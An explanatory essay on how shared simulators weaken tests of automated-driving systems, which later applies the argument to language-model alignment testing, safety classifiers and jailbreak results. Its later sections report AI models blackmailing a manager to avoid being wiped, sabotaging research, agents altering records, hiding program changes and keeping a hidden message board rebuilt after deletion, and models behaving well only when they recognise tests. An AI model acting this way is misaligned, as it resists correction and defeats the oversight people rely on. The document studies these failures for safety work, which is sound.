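*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026), a survey of generative models for driving, states that better-looking images do not necessarily lead to safer driving in closed loop. For example, a simulator can draw a wet road realistically but give it the grip of a dry one. How closely simulated data matches real data also depends on the sensor. Foretellix describes cameras as relatively easy to simulate and radar as the hardest, because reflections from guardrails and wet roads create "ghost" objects that move realistically. A simulator without these reflections would not train a system to ignore the ghost objects.

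There is no accepted way to express all this as a single number. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, writes that a simulator's accuracy depends on its configuration, which makes direct comparisons between toolchains extremely difficult. He works for rFpro, a simulation company that belongs to an industry group trying to define common measures.

### One wrong assumption in the label, the model and the test

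A test in the training simulator can't reveal an error in the simulator. For example, a checker that uses dry-road friction in the rain requires a stopping distance of 45.5 m at 20 m/s instead of 71.0 m, and a test that uses the same friction value won't detect the mistake.

1. The generator produces a wet road with an obstacle 60 m ahead, and the checker labels it "safe".
2. The model learns to answer "safe".
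3. An open-loop test with new wet-road scenes takes its answers from the same checker, and marks the model right every time.
4. In a closed-loop test, the car brakes at 45.5 m. The simulator also uses dry-road friction, so the car stops just in time.
5. The coverage record shows that the wet-road buckets are full.

The score is perfect, and it would have been just as perfect if the friction value had been right. It therefore carries no information about that value. In terms of Bayes' theorem, the odds that the value is wrong change by the factor

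P(pass | value wrong) / P(pass | value right)

which here is 1/1. If an engineer thought before the test that there was a 10% chance of an error, the chance is still 10% after a million passes. The passes do show that the model has learned the labels, which is worth knowing, but it is a different question.

Suppose the engineer tests the car on a real wet track, where it would pass 10% of the time if the value is wrong and 95% of the time if it is right. A single pass would reduce the chance that the value is wrong from 10% to about 1.2%, while a single failure would raise it to about 67%.

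The shared error can also make a better model look worse. A model that correctly brakes at 60 m will fail the open-loop test, because the expected answer is "safe". A developer who chooses models by test score will then keep the one that brakes too late.

### Degrees of independence

A developer can make a test more independent by changing one or more parts of the environment. Each change can reveal different faults.

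| What is different in the test | Faults it can reveal | Faults it may leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Memorised individual scenes | Anything wrong with the generator, images, physics or checker |
| Source recordings | Memorised streets, backgrounds and vehicles | Artefacts, wrong physics, checker errors |
| Renderer | Reliance on the first renderer's artefacts | Flaws common to both renderers, wrong physics, checker errors |
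| Checker | Coding mistakes, and wrong assumptions that the second checker does not share | Artefacts, and errors in requirements that both checkers follow |
| Team | Misread requirements, and properties that the first team never listed | Errors in shared tools, data or written requirements |
| Real roads and tracks | Artefacts, wrong physics, unrealistic traffic | Dangers too rare to meet or too risky to stage |

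The tests in the table can expose different errors, so the table does not rank them. Another renderer will never expose the friction error, but a second checker based on measured stopping distances could, without rendering any images. A developer should therefore start with the assumption that seems most doubtful and choose a test whose result would be different if that assumption were wrong.

Testing with a new random seed is still worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort and reveals when a model has memorised its training scenes. Testing on new source recordings reveals more problems. The Delft researchers used separate drives for their test scenes, so their planners could not score well by memorising the streets.

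A separate team is less independent if it uses the same tools. Foretellix, for example, connects its toolchain to Nvidia's rendering software. Two car companies that bought this combination could have separate staff and still get the same artefacts and wrong defaults.

Real driving is the only test in the table that does not depend on somebody's model of the world, but it is a slow way to find rare dangers. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 km, a test car has to drive that far on average to meet it. Staging the situation on a track is much faster. An afternoon of braking on wet asphalt would be enough to find the friction error, but somebody has to decide to test in the wet.

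Even real tests lose their independence when developers know them in advance. The emergency braking tests in new-car safety ratings (NCAP) use fixed speeds, layouts and types of dummy. Foretellix describes demonstrations in 2022 and 2023 in which Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, changed these slightly, for example by using a child instead of an adult or having the pedestrian cross at an angle. In many cases, cars with five-star ratings braked too late or not at all. This evidence is not neutral, because Luminar had an interest in showing that existing cars needed better sensors and Foretellix sells software for testing such variations, but the failures are what one would expect from systems tuned to a fixed test.

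Repeated use weakens any test in the same way. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a planner, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and tests each on its own random sample of 100 scenes. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 87%. The developer then needs fresh scenes to measure that version's true pass rate. Keeping a final test away from the people who train the system avoids this problem only until they use its results to make the next version.

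### One shared environment or two

Foretellix's toolchain shows why it is attractive to use one environment for both training and testing. One product generates synthetic scenes, another measures coverage and performance in both simulated and recorded drives, and the company offers them for both purposes. A change in the sensors can make recorded data useless, but engineers can replay a simulated scenario after moving a sensor.

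Two separate simulators would also offer that last advantage, but there are other reasons to share one. Building a second environment is expensive. Two environments may also define a cut-in differently, so that nobody can compare the scenes the system trained on with the tests it passed. Repairs are quicker in a shared environment because, when an engineer corrects the friction value, new labels and new tests both use the corrected value, although somebody still has to relabel the old scenes and retrain the model.

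But the engineer has to discover the error first, which is harder when training and testing share an environment. Inconsistencies between separate environments are inconvenient, but they also expose mistakes. For example, a system trained on dry-road friction would fail wet-road tests that used a measured value, and somebody would investigate.

A reasonable compromise is to share the parts that take a lot of work to build but are easy to inspect, such as the language for describing scenes, the road maps and the definitions of coverage buckets. The final test should have its own source recordings, its own checker, and physical values taken from separate measurements. A second renderer matters most for systems that work directly from camera images. Real driving is still needed, because this arrangement will miss any danger that the shared scene language can't express.

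### Standards and rules in late 2026

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published two relevant documents. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that has not broken down but can't cope with a situation. Under this standard, developers should look for unknown dangerous situations as well as test the known ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including training and test data from the first requirements to later maintenance. A PAS, or publicly available specification, has a lower status than a full international standard. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

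The United Nations rules will have legal force, but the main one, draft Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, is not yet in effect. Under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries that belong to the relevant agreement have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Countries that object, or that give notice that they will not apply it yet, are exempt.

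A parallel document, a Global Technical Regulation, works differently. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, states that each country that has signed the underlying agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of the text into its own law. A country that can't do so must explain why.

UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". According to London's account of the draft technical regulation, manufacturers have to document each toolchain's scope, assumptions, limitations and numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. Accuracy has to be proportionate to the risk, but the draft doesn't set a required level. These rules could expose the friction error, but only if the manufacturer compares simulated and real stops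 on a wet road. It would then have to explain why a car that stops in 45.5 m in the simulator takes 71.0 m on a track.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the draft regulation on test data. Manufacturers must state the methods, measures and targets they use to show reasonable coverage of the system's operating conditions. Assessors will check whether simulation, track and road tests are relevant and consistent, and whether together they provide enough coverage. Foretellix sells tools for this and presents the rule as confirming its approach. Coverage alone would not have helped in the friction example, where the wet-road buckets were full. The requirement to combine simulation with track and road tests is more valuable, because track and road results do not depend on the simulator's physics.

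Assessors can also run their own tests. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a proposed explanation of the regulation would let them use the manufacturer's safety case to choose scenarios and run them virtually. If they use the manufacturer's toolchain, the scenes will be new, but the physics, rendering and possibly the checkers will be the same. Such tests could reveal that a system has memorised its earlier tests, but not that the simulator is wrong.

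Some rules on simulators already apply. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver-assistance systems, took effect in September 2024 and includes an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles has similar criteria.

Work on training data is less advanced. The UN is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for formal submission in June 2027. One draft lists distribution shift, where conditions in use differ from the training data, as a data management risk. Another, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, notes that existing rules may need review to deal with AI testing.

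## Applying the scheme to language models

When the system under test is a language model, the scenario generator writes texts or simulated tasks, in which the model may be able to send emails or run programs. Engineers can measure the grip of a wet road, but no measurement will settle whether an AI system that reads a company's email should report suspected fraud, so the right response comes from written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its principles a constitution. The checker is often a second language model, called a judge, that decides whether a response is acceptable.

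A judge model can assess almost any text, which no handwritten rule can do. But its mistakes are harder to find than a missing 2 in a formula, and if it comes from the same family as the model under test, it may make the same errors. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a judge to measure how much dangerous information people had extracted from a model. The judge compared each answer with a list of expected points, and some long answers scored well even though the researchers thought they were much less useful than their scores suggested.

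### Hollander's coverage map

In 2026 Hollander proposed coverage-driven alignment, which applies his earlier scheme to the behaviour of language models. (An aligned model is one that acts as its developers intend.) The developer lists properties of situations that might lead a model astray, such as the kind of temptation, the model's role, what it knows, how much is at stake and which principle applies. Each bucket combines two properties, and the generator varies the others at random. Hollander gives three examples, with figures that he made up to show the format:

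| Temptation | Model's role | Tests run, as a share of those expected | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

The third bucket has the highest failure rate, but the first has had less than a quarter of its tests, so its 0.5% is not very reassuring. The procedure runs as follows:

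1. Write a few training texts for each bucket, such as stories about an AI facing that temptation, and train the model on them.
2. Test the model in every bucket.
3. Write more texts for the weak buckets, covering the general area of each failure, then retrain and retest.
4. Carry out any long reinforcement learning, and test every bucket again.
5. If some buckets have got worse, repair the model directly, or go back to the version before reinforcement learning, add texts and repeat that stage.
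6. Decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

Suppose a model running a simulated company secretly fixes prices with a competitor in one or two runs. Hollander would first vary the details of those runs to see how widely the failure occurs. If the map already has a bucket for price-fixing, the model probably needs more training on it. If nobody had thought of price-fixing, the failure is a specification error, and the developer has to add price-fixing to the map, the tests and the training texts. He suggests reading antitrust cases for ideas, much as developers of self-driving cars read accident reports.

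The chief executive is Hollander's hardest case. Running a business well can involve withholding information, which is close to deception, and a realistic test would have to simulate months of dealings with competitors, regulators and a board. Each kind of business and each strategy also adds new properties to the list. Hollander suggests testing one kind of business at a time or organising the map by kinds of harm, but he considers the problem unsolved.

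Nobody has tested the proposal. Hollander presents it as an analogy with chips and cars, and he has no results showing that a coverage map makes a language model safer.

### Teaching Claude Why

Hollander wanted to extend work that Anthropic had already done without an explicit map. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a failure that had appeared in tests of the Claude 4 models. In one test, while handling a company's email, the model learns that a manager is about to wipe it and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

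Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, without tools such as email. They think the model reverted in the unfamiliar setting to what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AIs. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A coverage record would have shown the gap, but only if someone had thought to include a column for tools.

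The first attempted fix used about 10,000 generated scenarios similar to the tests. Each gave Claude a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, a set-up known as a honeypot. A judge kept only the transcripts in which Claude avoided the unethical option. Training on these reduced the failure rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with a preference model, the learned scorer that Anthropic used in its ordinary chat training, worked even less well. The group thinks the preference model's scores were a poor measure of proper behaviour in such situations.

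For the next version, the researchers gave Claude an additional instruction while it wrote its responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The responses now tended to explain why the unethical option was wrong, and the failure rate fell to about 3%. The improvement came from these reasons, which the judge did not check. It was a partial checker that applied the same test to both sets of responses and looked only at what the model did.

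In a third set, called "difficult advice", the user rather than the AI faces the dilemma and asks Claude for help. Claude wrote the requests, revised them to sound more natural, and drafted answers. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and this version became the label. The model was trained on the request and the answer but not the constitution, much as a planner learns from a solver's path without access to the exact positions the solver used.

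The researchers also generated documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided each into subtypes, wrote several documents for each subtype, and then revised and scored them. The model learned to predict the next word in these documents, so the text itself served as the labels. About 12,000 of the texts were stories in which an AI character thinks through an awkward situation. Adding these stories to the other documents cut failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

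Amounts in the table are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The first five rows give the average failure rate over three honeypot tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The last two rows cover blackmail only and start from a different model.

| Training text | Tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, unethical option avoided | 30 million | 22% | 15% |
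| Honeypots, with reasons | about 30 million | 22% | about 3% |
| Honeypots, with reasons | about 85 million | 22% | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | 22% | 0–1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewrite | about 3 million | 22% | 19% |
| Constitution documents and some stories | over 300 million | over 60% | 25% |
| Constitution documents with an emphasis on stories | not given | 65% | 19% |

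Demonstrations that included reasons cut misalignment by a factor of about seven. The advice set, which also consists of example conversations, did at least as well as the documents with a hundredth as much text. Hollander's summary, that demonstrations barely helped while documents and stories cut misalignment by a factor of more than three, is therefore fair only for demonstrations without reasons. The factors are hard to compare because the starting points and tests differed, but documents do not clearly beat good demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues recommend using both.

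### Unlike tests and reinforcement learning

Training on honeypots improved the model's behaviour on honeypots but not on a broader automated assessment, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the advice set gave the best overall result on that assessment, although the set looked less like the honeypot tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It was trained on the synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots.

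Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence because it was one of two released models trained on the honeypots. Later models were not, so their scores are stronger evidence. But Anthropic published the blackmail scenario in 2025, and later models' training data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models originally trained before the scenario was published.

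The group tested whether the gains would last by putting four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. Three had first trained on constitution documents, and two of those had also trained on carefully written conversations. The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment does not show what would happen if months of training rewarded profit, which is the case that worries Hollander. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

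A separate experiment added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat tasks and varied the background instructions. The model improved somewhat faster on the honeypot tests, even though the tools were useless for the chat tasks. This is modest evidence that it helps to vary properties that seem irrelevant to the right answer.

New failures have also appeared outside the original tests. In a later study of simulated deployments, Anthropic describes AI agents altering records, hiding a change to a program, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting for them. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

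### Classifiers trained from a written constitution

Another Anthropic project uses classifiers to predict whether conversations contain dangerous information, so that the software can block those that do. The labels are simpler here, since each training text only needs to be marked "harmful" or "harmless".

Sharma and colleagues start with a list of restricted topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and a list of permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests and answers for the topics on both lists, and each text gets its label from its topic. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the texts for variety, which should leave the labels unchanged.

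As with generated street scenes, the label is right only if the generator follows the request. A model's refusal to write a harmful text would enter the training set labeled "harmful", so the researchers filter refusals out. They also dropped one source of automatically generated examples because its supposedly harmless texts were too close to the restricted topics.

Adding texts generated from the permitted list improved detection by more than 40%, even though the training data already contained ordinary harmless text. The researchers had set the threshold for blocking to limit false alarms. A classifier that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to do this, so it misses more real dangers. Harmless generated scenes similarly help a driving system that might otherwise brake at anything that looks rendered.

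An early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. An improved version, trained to recognise only chemical-weapons content, blocked 95% of a set of generated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It raised running costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled. It also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level test, so chemists would notice it more than other users.

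*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which begins with a probe. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer, so running it takes almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. The table compares this design with three others. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it obtains detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

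| System | Relative cost of the safeguard | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

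The final design clearly uses much less compute, but its improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, and two of the designs that used more compute refused less than the final one. The gain in security is uncertain. At the previous generation's rate, we would expect 198,000 attempts to reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none.

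The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the label describes the whole conversation. If two conversations begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, the shared opening gets both labels, just as the same view of the van does with and without a hidden pedestrian. The probe would learn to output a 50% chance of harm for that opening.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the penalty at each position t the weight

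w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights differ. A positive score means that harm is more likely than not. If the score is −3 in the harmless opening and +3 in the harmful part, each position in the harmful part counts about 400 times as much. The probe can then call the opening harmless at almost no cost. In a conversation that stays harmless, a confident false alarm receives a large weight, so the training strongly discourages it.

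### Does character make coverage superfluous?

A reader of Hollander's proposal objected that it adds little to Anthropic's approach, which is to try to give Claude a good character. The reader argued that nobody expects chief executives to become more ethical just because they have faced more situations, but accepted that coverage could still help detect damage from reinforcement learning.

Hollander replied that the map is meant to show where the character training has worked and where it hasn't. He added that relying on character makes the map more necessary, because "be of good character" doesn't explicitly cover price-fixing or what to do when the rules change halfway through a project.

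In Anthropic's results, three million tokens of advice improved behaviour in quite different situations, so a developer may not need training texts for every bucket. But Sonnet 4.5 did very well on the blackmail test and worse elsewhere, which a narrow set of tests would have missed. The case for coverage therefore seems stronger for testing than for choosing training texts. A developer could compare the two approaches to training by giving one copy of a model new texts aimed at its weak buckets and another copy the same amount of general advice, then testing both in situations that neither set of texts covers.

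### Failure rates against an adversary

Hollander himself also objects that failure rates lose much of their meaning in security, because attackers search for weaknesses, whereas a car encounters rain by chance. Someone who finds a weakness that turned up only once in 198,000 attempts can then use it every time. The effort needed to find a weakness is more informative, and Cunningham and colleagues report that finding this one took 30 hours.

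Among the attacks on the final system, they found no universal jailbreak, which is a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues had also reported none after an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attacks on their early version, but Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that a bug bounty on the earlier classifiers did produce one. Failing to find a universal jailbreak is therefore only limited evidence that none exists.

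Hollander thinks a model's own behaviour can be tested like a car's if the model mostly behaves well but fails in unusual situations. Failure rates by bucket are useful in that case. But a capable model that already pursues its own aims may look for gaps in the tests, which he considers a security problem.

Hollander's August 2026 post on the Foretellix blog is about catching misalignment before that stage. He wrote it in response to security incidents at OpenAI and calls for slower AI development. He proposes that developers return to the last version of the model saved before the problem, try a repair, test it under intense reinforcement learning, and repeat until the repair holds. Laboratories already retrain and retest after failures. He adds the coverage map, so that each failure leads to new properties, tests and checkers, and the developer keeps a record of what remains unchecked.

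Retraining from an earlier version is slow and expensive. Hollander suggests dividing training into shorter phases and testing repairs with cheap, reversible adjustments before retraining fully. The developer also has to know which version was still sound. According to Hollander's post, OpenAI's agents had been running a hidden message board inside an internal software repository since early May. OpenAI wiped it in July without knowing it was there, and the agents rebuilt it within days. Tests of one agent at a time would probably have missed this, and Hollander recommends testing groups of agents for collusion.

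### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better because it notices that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those, but fails in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Its measured failure rate will be 1%, a tenth of the rate in use. More tests of the same kind will make this estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

Generated text, like rendered images, has artefacts that could let a model recognise a test. Kutasov and colleagues' instructions to Claude for writing training texts show some of these artefacts. Generated users introduced themselves by name and wrote long, well-organised messages with more background than a real person would give. The instructions for documents also banned overused names such as Chen and Sarah. Removing these habits makes the texts more realistic, but a more capable model may notice subtler artefacts.

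Hollander recommends constantly introducing new situations and randomly varying details such as timing and the computer's set-up, so that the model can't be sure whether it is being tested. He expects an arms race as models become better at sensing their surroundings. Uncertainty would not stop a model that hides its abilities both in tests and in real use, so he would run tests of ability alongside tests of behaviour. None of these measures would defeat a sufficiently capable model that was already misaligned. Returning to an earlier version would not reliably help either, because a version that had passed by recognising its tests would look safe.
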